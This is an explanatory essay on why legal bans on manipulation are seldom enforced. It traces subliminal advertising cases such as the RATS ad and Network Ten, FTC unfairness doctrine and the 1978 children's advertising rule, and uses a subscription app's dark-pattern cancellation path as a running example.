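# Why bans on manipulative persuasion techniques so often go unenforced

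## What is a ban on manipulation, and how can we tell whether it is enforced?

A ban on manipulation is a legal rule against influencing people in ways that bypass or distort their judgement. Several branches of law contain such rules. Broadcasting rules in many countries forbid subliminal advertising, which uses stimuli too brief or faint for viewers to perceive consciously. In the United States, the national consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair business practices. Newer laws in the United States and Europe prohibit dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a hidden cancel button. Under the much older doctrine of undue influence, courts can set aside gifts, contracts and wills obtained by improper pressure or abuse of trust. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act extends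 the idea to artificial intelligence.

Bans on manipulation have a reputation for going unenforced. Some deserve it, having produced almost no cases over decades, but others have led to very large settlements. We therefore need to check whether a ban really goes unenforced before trying to explain why. To do that, we need to know exactly what it forbids and what would count as enforcing it.

### Manipulation, deception and coercion

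Suppose a fitness app sells a subscription for $15 a month, and a customer can join with one click. To cancel, she has to open three menus and click past six screens of offers and questions, and the company charges her card every month until she finishes.

The company can try to keep her honestly, by telling her about new classes or offering a lower price. This is persuasion, because it gives her reasons to stay that she can weigh for herself.

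In *Manipulation* (2025), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein defines coercion as the threatened or actual application of force. He also accepts a somewhat wider use that includes an employer who threatens to fire anyone unwilling to work on Saturdays. The fitness company would coerce its customer if it threatened to send debt collectors after anyone who left. Coercion is usually open, because a threat works only if the customer knows what she faces.

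Deception means causing a false belief through a statement, an omission or a design. The company deceives if its sign-up page falsely promises cancellation in one click, and also if the page advertises a free trial without mentioning that a paid plan follows. Sunstein points out that people can deceive without saying anything false, and gives the example of a seller who advertises an airline ticket at "just $199" and leaves out the fees that bring it to $299.

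Now suppose the company threatens nobody and every word on its pages is true. The customer knows the price and knows she can cancel. She still pays for five months she did not want, because she could not find the cancellation link, or found it and gave up on the fourth screen. This is manipulation, and Sunstein's article *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice* uses this "easy in, hard out" design as a leading example.

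Philosophers disagree about what makes such a design manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The fitness app's cancellation path can involve all three. The buried link is a hidden influence, which is how one prominent account defines manipulation. The six screens are in plain view and resemble nagging, which most people call manipulative although its target can hardly fail to notice it. A button labelled "No thanks, I don't care about my health" is meant to make the customer feel unwarranted guilt, which fits the trickery account.

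Lawmakers face the same disagreement when they define manipulation. A ban on hidden influence leaves the six screens lawful, while a ban on any influence other than rational argument covers the screens but also the applicant who dresses up for a job interview.

### The four parts of a ban

Legislators have mostly avoided the philosophical question by building bans out of more concrete parts. A ban may name a technique, require an effect on people's choices, require harm, require intent, or combine these. Applied to the fitness app, they look like this:

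| Part of the ban | What the rule might forbid | What an authority would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Making cancellation longer than sign-up | One click to join, nine to leave |
| Effect on choice | Designs that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise make | Customers who stayed would have left if the path had been short |
| Harm | Designs that cause significant loss | What customers paid for months they did not want |
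| Intent | Designs meant to defeat the customer's decision | What managers knew and wanted when they approved the nine clicks |

Each part that legislators add is one more thing for the authority to prove and for the company to contest. If an authority had a four-in-five chance of proving each of four parts, and the chances were independent, it would prove all four only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The odds are better in real cases because one document can help prove more than one part. An internal test showing that extra screens halve cancellations is evidence of effect, and also of intent if managers then kept the screens.

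Some parts are also harder to prove than others. Anyone with a phone can prove the technique by counting clicks. Proving the effect on choice means showing what people would have done on a page they never saw, and the company usually holds the best evidence of that. The same design may also defeat one customer and only annoy another. Intent is hard to prove when a company automatically tests many versions of a page and keeps whichever loses the fewest subscribers, because possibly nobody intended to trap customers.

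Legislators still have good reasons to add parts. A ban on long cancellation paths would catch a bank that adds a confirmation screen to stop thieves from closing customers' accounts, and a company could escape it by inventing a trick that the rule does not mention. A ban that depends on effect and harm would spare the bank and cover the new trick, but violations would be harder to prove. Some laws reduce this trade-off with a presumption, which treats a fact as proved once certain other facts are shown, unless the opponent rebuts it.

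### From breach to sanction

Proving a breach is a late step in enforcement. First a company breaks the rule, someone notices, someone complains, and an authority opens a case. Once the authority proves the breach, it imposes a remedy, and companies change their conduct. An authority can also investigate without a complaint, but most agencies rely heavily on reports from the public.

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the early part of the chain into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury by recognising an experience as harmful, blames by holding someone at fault for it, and claims by asking that party for a remedy. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Compensation claims for asbestosis, a lung disease, began only when the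 workers came to see the trouble as an illness. Drawing on earlier studies, the paper argued that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most of the rest drop out at these early stages.

Victims of manipulation are probably less likely to complain than victims of most other wrongs, because a technique that works well leaves them thinking the choice was their own. A subscriber who never looks at her card statement doesn't know she has been harmed, and one who notices the charges may blame herself for being disorganised instead of blaming the company.

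The best figures on complaints concern fraud. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) draws on three FTC-sponsored surveys, from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45 percent of victims complained to someone beyond family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Fewer than 3 percent told any government body, and fewer than 1 percent told a state authority or a federal agency. The victims most like unwilling subscribers, those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, complained most, at 61 percent, though that figure includes complaints to the seller or the bank. If the fitness app trapped 100,000 people and they behaved like the average fraud victim, state and federal authorities would hear from fewer than 1,000 of them. The true number would probably be lower, since fraud victims can at least identify a false promise.

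The number of complaints also depends on how hard it is to complain. In October 2020 the FTC replaced its seven-step online complaint form with a two-step one that put more emphasis on how reports help other people. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, found that complaints rose 28 percent from just before the switch to just after it. The number of people arriving at the site did not change, but more of them finished the form. Complaint rates also differ between communities. Grosz and Raval cite earlier work by Raval on nine enforcement actions, in which victims from heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as those from heavily White areas. An agency that chooses its cases by complaint volume will more often miss wrongs whose victims are less likely to complain.

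### Four readings of an empty record

A dormant rule is one that stays in force for a long time but leads to few or no cases. Four situations can produce that record, and more than one may apply at once.

A ban may produce no cases because nobody is breaking it. Companies may fear the penalty, in which case the ban is a success, or the technique may never have made anyone money, in which case the ban is irrelevant. To find out, someone has to inspect conduct directly, without waiting for complaints. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) did this for subscriptions in early 2024, when officials from 27 authorities examined the websites and apps of 642 traders. ICPEN (2024) reported that 75.7 percent used at least one dark pattern and 66.8 percent used two or more. These figures make general good behaviour an unlikely explanation for a lack of cases about subscription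 design, but they are not a count of breaches. When the FTC announced the same results, it wrote of "possible" dark patterns, and whether a design is unlawful depends on which of the four parts the local rule contains. Researchers could separate fear of the penalty from lack of interest in the technique by comparing conduct before and after a ban, or between countries with and without one.

Breaches may also go undetected. Researchers can estimate how many by studying a moment when scrutiny suddenly rises. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds already under way. Suppose ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at 3 firms in 100, and intense scrutiny exposes it at 9 in 100 otherwise similar firms. Ordinary scrutiny then catches at most a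 third of the fraud, since even intense scrutiny may miss some. The paper's actual estimate is that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. A court order or leak that opened many companies' cancellation data at once could allow a similar estimate for manipulative design.

In other cases, authorities know about breaches but do not act. The evidence is in agency files, which record complaints, investigations opened and dropped, staff numbers, and officials' reasons for closing cases. Many complaints but few investigations suggest that the agency lacks money or interest. If it opens many investigations but reaches few decisions, that suggests officials could not prove everything the ban requires.

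Finally, authorities may act against the conduct under a different law. The FTC or a state attorney general might pursue the fitness company for charging cards without clear consent. There would then be no case under the ban on manipulation, even though the company paid heavily. To detect this, a researcher has to sort cases by what the defendant did rather than by the statute the complaint cites.

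We cannot tell these situations apart by counting cases alone. Ten cases would be strong enforcement if there had been twelve breaches, and almost none if there had been 100,000. Felstiner and colleagues warned that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced" and manipulated, and the FTC's new form shows how easily a change in procedure can alter the numbers. Counting cases also gives a warning letter to one shop the same weight as a settlement covering millions of subscribers, and it leaves out the last step in the chain, which is whether companies changed their designs.

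### Why law seldom forbids manipulation as such

The best-known explanation for why there are so few cases is that there are few bans. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, asked why the law rarely polices manipulation when it has long dealt with force, lies and deception. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative and a road sign about deer clearly is not, but a website redesigned to draw customers towards the most expensive products falls in between, and so, in a mild way, does a waiter's tone of voice. A general ban would be too vague for people to know what it prohibits, and so broad that it would cover behaviour hardly anyone wants to punish.

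In the United States, free speech protections are another obstacle. Sunstein cites *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a well-known minister partly because "outrageousness" was too subjective a standard for juries. Government may forbid false or deceptive advertising, but it needs a powerful justification to restrict advertising that is neither. Some manipulation may also do good, since frightening pictures on cigarette packets could save lives that a printed statistic would not.

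His answer is to regulate particular commercial practices, and in 2015 he pointed to low introductory "teaser" rates on credit cards as an example. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of his book, Sunstein (2025) argued for recognising a moral right against manipulation, but advised lawmakers to begin with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. The lack of a general ban is not so odd, because the law does not forbid lying in general either, as he noted in an earlier paper, *Manipulation As Theft*.

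*The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* (Posner, 2016), a reply to Sunstein's 2015 article, disputes that the law has neglected manipulation, arguing that courts and regulators have always treated it as wrongful, as an indirect form of fraud. Posner and Sunstein differ partly because Sunstein looks for law aimed at manipulation itself, while Posner looks at how fraud law treats manipulators. If Posner is right, many bans should have empty enforcement records because manipulators are pursued under other laws, and searching by conduct should find cases that searching by statute misses.

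Sunstein's argument persuasively explains why legislatures do not write general bans, but it is much weaker at explaining why a narrow ban would go unenforced. A rule against nine-click cancellation is neither vague nor a serious threat to free speech, and the American constitution cannot explain why rules in Europe go unenforced. When a specific ban has no cases, the cause has to be something else, either what the authority must prove, who notices and complains, or whether another law is easier to use.

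## Why has almost nobody been punished for subliminal advertising?

The fear of subliminal advertising dates from 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed the messages "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" at cinema audiences every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Each flash lasted one three-thousandth of a second, too short for anyone to notice. Vicary reported that popcorn sales rose by 57 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent (Schiller, 1982–83, *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*). He could never repeat these results, and in 1962 he admitted that he had made up the experiment to attract customers to his failing business. By then American broadcasters had written a rule against the technique.

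### How the American rule came about

Vicary's claim alarmed politicians because television could carry hidden messages into people's homes. That autumn, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported in *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* that WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, had been sending invisible messages for two months. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had known nothing about it. Another article, *Subliminal Scare Stirs Congressmen*, described a progress report that FCC chairman John Doerfer had sent to about 20 worried members of Congress.

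The FCC chose not to ban the technique, although it told a senator that the Communications Act gave it several grounds to act. When Representative William Dawson of Illinois asked for an immediate moratorium that same year, the commission replied that a warning to broadcasters would be inappropriate and suggested that stations proceed with "caution". Two House bills died in committee. The FTC wanted to know whether hidden messages counted as improper advertising, and whether advertisers were using them to make false claims or run down competitors' products. Vicary said he did not fear regulation as long as it was reasonable and let everyone know the rules.

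The broadcasters' trade association issued a memo on subliminal advertising in November 1957, and in May 1958 it added a ban to its radio and television codes. The codes included no way to enforce it, and Schiller reports that the association never looked for subliminal messages. In 1971 the FCC still allowed stations to use them in entertainment programmes.

The FCC changed its position because of an advertisement for a toy named Husker-Du. Several television stations ran it before Christmas 1973 with the words "Get it" hidden in the footage, and the FCC and the FTC received complaints. The advertiser, the Premium Corporation of America, blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at a production house in Minneapolis and withdrew the advertisement voluntarily. On 24 January 1974 the FCC declared in a public notice that broadcasters who used subliminal techniques were acting against the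 public interest, and that "whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive".

On paper, the ban on subliminal advertising should be one of the easiest to enforce. Under its notice, the FCC infers intent from the technique itself, and neither the effect on viewers' choices nor any harm matters. An official with a recording of the broadcast would mainly have to find the hidden frame.

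The FCC's 1974 notice lacks the authority of a regulation, so to punish a station the FCC would have to argue that the station had failed in its general duty to serve the public interest. The federal regulations have an entry headed "Subliminal perception", but it only cites that notice and a 1977 information bulletin. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* lists the same two references as current law in January 2025. The FCC is also reluctant to police content of any kind. In a 1999 guide for the public, it explained that the law forbids it to censor broadcasts and that its role in overseeing programmes is therefore "very limited".

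### Two agencies and no inspectors

In September 1981 Schiller, who was writing for a New York University law review, telephoned the FCC to ask about its record. A compliance officer told him that questions came up from time to time but "no one has been caught doing it yet". There were no decisions and no pending court cases. The FCC referred him to the FTC, as it routinely did with such inquiries, and an FTC staff attorney referred him back to the FCC's policy statement.

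The attorney added that the FTC could use its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices, but would have to prove that someone had used the technique intentionally and that it had significantly affected commerce. This requirement restored much of the burden that the FCC had removed in 1974. The FTC was also relying on complaints from rival advertisers, who would probably struggle to learn of a message that viewers cannot see. None had complained since the FCC's notice.

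Responsibility was just as hard to assign within the industry. American law exempted broadcasters and advertising agencies from penalties for false advertising if they told the FTC who the advertiser was. The advertiser could then say it knew nothing about the hidden message, as the makers of Husker-Du did.

Schiller's account of these telephone calls is more reliable than his view of how common subliminal advertising was. He believed that subliminal messages saturated American advertising, largely on the word of the author Wilson Bryan Key, who claimed to find the letters S-E-X hidden in whisky advertisements and campaign portraits. Key's claims are weak evidence, because people who look for shapes in pictures of ice cubes will usually find some.

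In 1980 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms proposed to ban subliminal techniques in alcohol advertisements, which it then regulated. A minority of the companies and trade groups that responded, including the Schlitz brewery and the Wine Institute, supported the ban. Most of the others objected that subliminal advertising did not exist, or that the FCC, the FTC or the industry's own codes already prohibited it.

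At the hearing in September 1981, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies argued that a subliminal commercial would require a conspiracy among the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the television station. When asked whether anyone reviewed commercials for hidden messages, Adams said he knew of nobody who did, because the industry was confident there was nothing to find.

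The Husker-Du advertisement is a counterexample to his argument. If the company's account was true, one young man at a production house got a hidden message onto several stations, and nobody between him and the viewer noticed. The bureau had still not decided on its proposal a year after the hearing, though it later adopted the ban.

### The RATS advertisement

The best-known test of the FCC's policy came during the 2000 presidential election, when the Republican National Committee ran a television advertisement against Al Gore's prescription drug plan. As the narrator said that under the plan "bureaucrats decide", the word "RATS" flashed on the screen. According to a University of Michigan project page on subliminal messages, the advertisement ran more than 4,000 times in 33 markets over about two weeks.

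CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* quotes George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, dismissing the affair as "one frame out of 900", which would be about a thirtieth of a second in a 30-second American commercial. Alex Castellanos, who made the advertisement, said the word was a coincidence. Other Republicans said the flash was meant to make the advertisement more interesting to look at.

Gore's campaign publicised the word, and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC to investigate. Within days the FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have aired the advertisement. According to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*, the FCC asked whether, when and how often they had shown it, and whether anyone there had known about the word. It asked stations that had known to explain why they aired the advertisement anyway. The FCC also reminded the stations of its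 1974 policy and said it had not yet reached a conclusion.

The inquiry ended on 9 March 2001, when the chief of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau answered the senators by letter (DA 01-643). The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2001) for 12 March lists the letter alongside a press statement by Commissioner Gloria Tristani. The statement's title describes the letter as "dismissing" the senators' request for an investigation.

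The difficulty in this case was finding someone to punish. Almost none of the usual obstacles to enforcement were present. The footage was public, the stations were known, and the complainants were two senators with a strong interest in the outcome. The FCC's policy did not require proof that the word had changed any votes. However, the FCC regulates television stations and has no power over campaigns, so it could not punish the people who made the advertisement. It could punish the stations, but a station that had shown a tape supplied by a political party could plausibly say it had missed a single frame.

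### Complaints about invisible messages

Cases that begin with ordinary viewers face a basic problem, because a viewer who reports seeing a hidden message is either mistaken or saw one that was not fully hidden.

In the early years of subliminal broadcasting, complaints were a poor guide to whether it was happening. The Bangor station sent its invisible messages for two months without the FCC finding out. In 1962, an announcer on CBS told a national audience that the credits of *To Tell the Truth* contained subliminal messages, and many viewers complained. CBS later said the announcement was a hoax.

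More recent complaints show the same mismatch. The Black Vault, an online archive of government records, asked the FCC for all consumer complaints about subliminal advertising from the start of 2015 to mid-January 2017, and received a file containing ten. Most are about things the viewer clearly saw or heard. One person objected to the bell at the end of a Taco Bell commercial, arguing that it affected viewers as Pavlov's bell affected his dogs. Another could not delete a promotion from a list of recently watched programmes. A third was tired of getting up to fix the television whenever a sleeping-pill commercial imitated a faulty picture.

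Only three of the ten describe faint or very brief images of the kind the 1974 notice might cover. The most specific came from a viewer in Mission Viejo, California, in July 2016. The viewer reported that the word "TRUMP" had flashed in a box at about 8:30 a.m. on channel 7 in Los Angeles, during a news report about a brush fire. The viewer's husband was also watching and missed it.

The FCC replied five days later that it had no rules specifically about subliminal messages, but that it could propose a fine if someone proved that a broadcaster's advertisers had used them. It advised the viewer to write to the station and closed the complaint. Although the viewer had supplied the channel, date and time, the record contains no request to the station for a recording. Checking the footage would have taken a few minutes. The viewer may well have been wrong, but because the FCC did not check, we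 can't tell from the closed complaint.

The FCC closed eight of the other nine complaints. The ninth, about a sleeping-pill commercial, was still open with the Enforcement Bureau, though the viewer had complained about a distortion that anyone could see.

### Australia's case against Network Ten

One of the few proven breaches occurred in Australia, where the code for commercial television prohibited any technique that attempts to convey information through messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". During Network Ten's broadcast of the ARIA Music Awards on 28 October 2007, sponsors' logos flashed past as the presenters introduced the nominees. *Media Watch*, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC that scrutinises other media, reported on the flashes, and several people complained to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA).

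The breach was simple to prove. According to ScreenHub's *ACMA*, officials played the footage at slow speed and then frame by frame. They found that the network had used rapid cuts to try to convey information below or near the threshold of awareness, which broke clause 1.8.4 of the code. Because the clause included the word "near", they did not have to show that nobody could see the logos. They also did not have to show that anyone had bought anything. Network Ten argued that it had acted in good faith, but according to the news site Crikey's discussion of the ruling, ACMA rejected this defence because the network had inserted the logos deliberately and for commercial reasons.

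Network Ten faced only mild consequences. Marketing Mag's *Ten breached rules with subliminal ads* reports that the network had to circulate the findings to its production staff and stop using the technique. ACMA considered this proportionate because the breach was the first of its kind. *The Age* complained that the network had escaped a penalty and called for a review of the code. The University of Michigan page states that Australia and Britain punish subliminal advertising severely, but this case contradicts the claim about Australia.

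ACMA's reasoning also made the ban easy to avoid. Crikey describes the logos as lasting a single frame, but ACMA referred to a two-frame flash when it explained the decision to *Media Watch*. iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads* reports ACMA's explanation that a two-frame flash is near the threshold of awareness and breaks the code, while a three-frame flash is at or above the threshold and does not. Australian television shows 25 frames a second, so an editor could comply by holding each logo for 0.12 seconds instead of 0.08. *Media Watch* made the point by flashing advertisements for itself at both lengths.

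It is also doubtful that the logos manipulated anyone. Stephen Downes, who lectured in advertising at RMIT University in Melbourne, pointed out in Crikey that the programme had named the same sponsors openly, in words and pictures, throughout the evening. He thought the flashes were a clumsy attempt at graphic style, and he wanted the clause removed from the code. If he was right, ACMA had good reason to impose a light penalty, but such a penalty does little to deter other broadcasters.

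Many other places have similar bans. Schiller lists Belgium, Canada and England among the countries that had banned subliminal advertising by the early 1980s, and the EU's directive on audiovisual media now forbids subliminal techniques in advertising.

### Does the technique work?

Vicary's figures were false. The technique could still work, but early broadcast tests were not encouraging. In the 1950s the BBC broadcast a four-word subliminal news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 who replied, 150 said they had perceived something and only 20 got it right. These viewers knew a message was coming, which made it easier to spot, and the test measured perception, not persuasion. A Los Angeles station flashed "Drive safely" during the news, apparently without reducing accidents, and a station in Wichita, Kansas, unsuccessfully urged a murderer to contact the police chief. Neither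 station had a control group, so these are anecdotes.

Results from clinics are more favourable. In one experiment on weight control, the subliminal message "Mommy and I are one" reduced nervous snacking more than the neutral message "People are walking". The comparison with a neutral message is a strength because it separates the effect of the words from the effect of taking part in an experiment. But people at a weight control clinic already want to eat less, so the result is weak evidence that a subliminal message could persuade a stranger in a cinema to buy popcorn.

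Even the people selling the technique made modest claims about it to officials. Vicary said the messages could reach only psychologically receptive viewers. In January 1958 his company told members of Congress and the FCC that subliminal advertising could not turn a Republican into a Democrat, though it might persuade more people to vote.

Reviews of the scientific literature are even more sceptical. Downes quotes several in Crikey. One concluded that no empirical evidence showed an effect on attitudes or purchases. Another judged the influence on consumers' choices negligible, and a third found the clearest effects only in "highly contrived and artificial situations". Downes was also a market researcher, so he had an interest in defending his profession, but the reviewers were summarising controlled studies. A subliminal stimulus may well have small effects in a laboratory, where experimenters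 control what people look at and test them immediately afterwards, but an advertiser needs the effect to work on distracted people and last until they shop.

Weak evidence that subliminal messages affect behaviour also decided a well-known lawsuit. In Reno, Nevada, the parents of two young fans of the heavy metal band Judas Priest sued the band, blaming the hidden words "do it" in one of its songs for their sons' suicide attempts in 1985. According to the University of Michigan page's summary of the rulings, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect subliminal messages, because people who are unaware of a message cannot weigh it or answer it. He nevertheless found for the band in 1990 because the research did not establish that such messages could lead to conduct as serious as a suicide attempt. The strongest evidence showed only anxiety,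 distress or tension.

The Nevada ruling removes one common explanation for the lack of cases. Sunstein's worry about free speech applies to laws against manipulation in general, but the Nevada judge found that free speech does not protect subliminal messages. The parents lost because they had to prove that the messages had an effect, which the FCC's policy did not require.

### What the empty record means

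Cases are most likely rare because there are few serious breaches to find. An advertiser who hides a message gives up the chance to show people a product, a price or a reason to buy, and gets a small and unreliable effect at best. If anyone discovers the message, the advertiser also gets bad publicity. Adams told the alcohol hearing that Husker-Du had not done well in the market, and the RATS advertisement distracted Bush's campaign from its message in the weeks before an election.

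Some evidence suggests that punishment is rare because advertisers seldom use the technique. In 1981 an advertising source told Schiller that he dreaded the day when home audiences would freeze and enhance pictures on their video recorders. Millions of people have since been able to do that, and journalists and political opponents have strong reasons to try. If advertisers often hid single frames in their commercials, we would expect people to expose them regularly, but the famous exposures are decades apart.

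This inference is weaker for techniques other than inserted frames. According to a report prepared for Senator Wendell Anderson in 1978, a faint image laid over ordinary film does not show up in slow playback, as an inserted frame does. Viewers who examined recordings at home could therefore have missed faint images. Nobody has settled the matter by inspecting a large sample of broadcasts, as consumer agencies did with subscription websites in 2024. A regulator could now do this cheaply with software that compares successive frames and flags any image shown for less than a tenth of a second.

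It is harder to tell whether advertisers stay away because the technique is useless or because they fear the rules. Some people did use subliminal messages where the broadcasting rules did not apply. Warner Brothers acknowledged putting subliminal death masks in *The Exorcist*. Hal Becker, an inventor, charged shops $4,800 a year for a device that mixed "I am honest. I will not steal" into their background music, and he said that sales were booming. There was some demand, then, and the broadcasters' rules may have deterred a few experiments. But Becker's customers wanted to prevent theft, and his sales do not show that the device worked. Cinemas, where Vicary claimed his success, were also outside the FCC's control. If hidden messages had sold 57 percent more popcorn, cinema owners would have had a strong reason to keep using them.

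Official inaction is also part of the explanation. The FCC closed the "TRUMP" complaint without asking for the tape and dismissed the senators' request after writing to 217 stations. With so little evidence of harm, an agency can reasonably use its staff elsewhere. The drawback of this choice would become clear only if someone invented a version of the technique that worked. A Crikey reader defended Australia's rule on this ground, arguing that it at least warns broadcasters in advance. The American policy would offer less protection because it is addressed to licensed broadcasters, and much of the video people now watch comes from services without a broadcasting licence. The FTC can act against those services, but its attorney told Schiller that it would need proof of intent and of an impact on commerce.

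## How did the FTC's power over unfair practices go dormant and return?

The general power that an FTC attorney described to Schiller in 1981 comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" without naming any technique or industry. When Congress passed the Act in 1914, it chose not to list unfair practices because, according to a committee report, that would have been "an endless task". The original wording covered only unfair competition between businesses. Congress added the words about acts and practices in 1938 so that the FTC could protect consumers directly.

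The FTC has used its power over unfair practices intermittently, although a rule this open should suit forms of manipulation that nobody has thought of yet. It rarely used the power between 1964 and 1972, built an ambitious programme on it later in the 1970s, almost abandoned it in the 1990s and then began using it again.

### Unfairness and deception

Section 5 bans deceptive practices and unfair practices separately. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC (1983) set out this policy in a letter to a congressional committee. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice does more harm than good, whether or not it misled anyone.

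Deception is easier to prove than unfairness because the FTC doesn't have to weigh the practice's harm against its benefits. Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained in a 2003 speech that false claims almost never benefit customers, so the law assumes that the harm from a falsehood on an important point outweighs any benefit. A practice that deceives nobody may well have benefits, so the FTC has to weigh them against the harm.

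If the fitness app falsely promises cancellation in one click, the FTC can bring a deception case by showing that the promise was false and mattered to customers. The agency needs its power over unfair practices if the site's statements are all true and the company has only made the cancellation link hard to find.

### How the power grew

The FTC first defined unfairness in 1964, a few months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. To justify a rule requiring health warnings on cigarettes, it said that unfairness depended on whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers. The FTC never enforced the rule, because Congress replaced it with a milder warning. In *Three Rules and a Constitution*, MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz suggest that it may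 still be the most important rule the agency ever wrote, largely because of the definition.

The definition gained force in 1972 through a case the FTC lost. The agency had accused Sperry & Hutchinson, a trading-stamp company, of unfair competition. The Supreme Court ruled against the FTC because the agency had tried the case on one theory and defended it on another. But the Court cited the three questions with apparent approval and compared the FTC to a court of equity, which can consider fairness as well as the letter of the law. FTC officials concluded that a bad answer to any one question might be enough to make a practice unfair. On that reading, they could ban a practice as immoral without showing that it hurt anyone or asking whether customers benefited from it.

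In 1975 Congress gave the FTC a detailed procedure for writing industry-wide rules. Rules mattered because the FTC can seek fines from a company that knowingly breaks one, but generally not from a company whose practice it is calling unfair for the first time. MacLeod and colleagues list 28 major rulemakings from around this time, on subjects from funerals to hearing aids. Seven of the nine rules proposed before 1975 took effect, including one on negative-option plans, under which customers pay unless they refuse. Only six of the 19 proposed from 1975 onwards did.

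Michael Pertschuk, President Carter's FTC chairman, wanted to go further. In December 1977 he suggested that the FTC could use its power over unfair practices against companies that hired illegal immigrants, cheated on their taxes or repeatedly broke environmental law.

### The plan to restrict children's advertising

In April 1978 the FTC proposed a rule on television advertising to children, after petitions from three advocacy groups. The rule would have banned all advertising in programmes with many viewers too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell things. For children between about 8 and 11, it would have banned advertisements for the foods most dangerous to teeth. Companies that advertised other sugary foods to this group would have had to pay for health messages to balance their advertisements.

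This was in effect a rule about manipulation. Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that the staff reasoned from subliminal advertising. The FTC and Congress saw hidden messages as a basic form of deception because they got past people's mental defences. The staff thought that a four-year-old who does not know she is watching an advertisement is in much the same position. One psychologist described how a very young child sees Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot of Sugar Frosted Flakes, as a friend who loves him and wants him to grow up big and strong.

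The staff argued that such advertising was both deceptive and unfair, but the proposal relied mainly on unfairness. Foote and Mnookin (1980) pointed out in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* that unfairness had few legal precedents, while deception was well established and had clearer limits.

### The backlash

Opposition began before the FTC had formally proposed anything. On 1 March 1978, shortly after the staff finished their report, *The Washington Post* published an editorial calling the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". The newspaper usually supported an active FTC. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) reports that Pertschuk came to see the editorial as a turning point for the agency.

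Cereal, sugar, candy and toy companies joined broadcasters and farmers in funding the fight against the FTC's proposal. Cigarette makers contributed too because they expected to be the next target. Westen puts the fund at $16 million, a quarter of the FTC's budget. He thinks the staff was wrong to put so many remedies into one proposal, since this gave every potential opponent a reason to join the fight. A federal court then disqualified Pertschuk for bias because he had spoken candidly about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the ruling, but he withdrew anyway, leaving four commissioners to vote.

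Congress was still arguing over a bill to limit the FTC's powers when the agency's funding ran out in the spring of 1980. About a week earlier, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti had advised that an agency without funding must close and threatened to prosecute officials who kept working. Government Executive's *That Time a Lawyer Invented the Government Shutdown* (2022) describes the FTC's one-day closure on 1 May as the first under his opinion.

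Beales presents the FTC's closure as Congress's reaction to the children's proposal. Politics did cause the funding lapse, but the lapse led to a shutdown only because of a new legal opinion. Congress had also already moved to limit the agency's power sharply. A *Washington Post* report from the day of the closure, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019), noted that the FTC closed despite this last-minute action. Newspapers showed FTC attorneys packing the files of active investigations into boxes.

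The statute that followed on 28 May 1980 did more lasting damage. A provision still in the U.S. Code bars the FTC from issuing a rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in any "substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that such advertising is unfair. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a broader, temporary provision barred the FTC from spending money in fiscal years 1980 to 1982 on new unfairness rules about any commercial advertising. Congress later extended that bar to 1983.

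The permanent ban applies only to rules that treat advertising to children as unfair. The FTC can still bring individual cases about such advertising, and it can still write a rule that treats it as deceptive. Jennifer Pomeranz, a lawyer at Yale's centre for food policy, later recommended the deception route because free speech law does not protect deceptive messages and the deception standard fits the science on children. She added that Congress would have to let the FTC use the simpler rulemaking procedure that other agencies follow. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024) included a section to restore the FTC's power to write rules on children's advertising.

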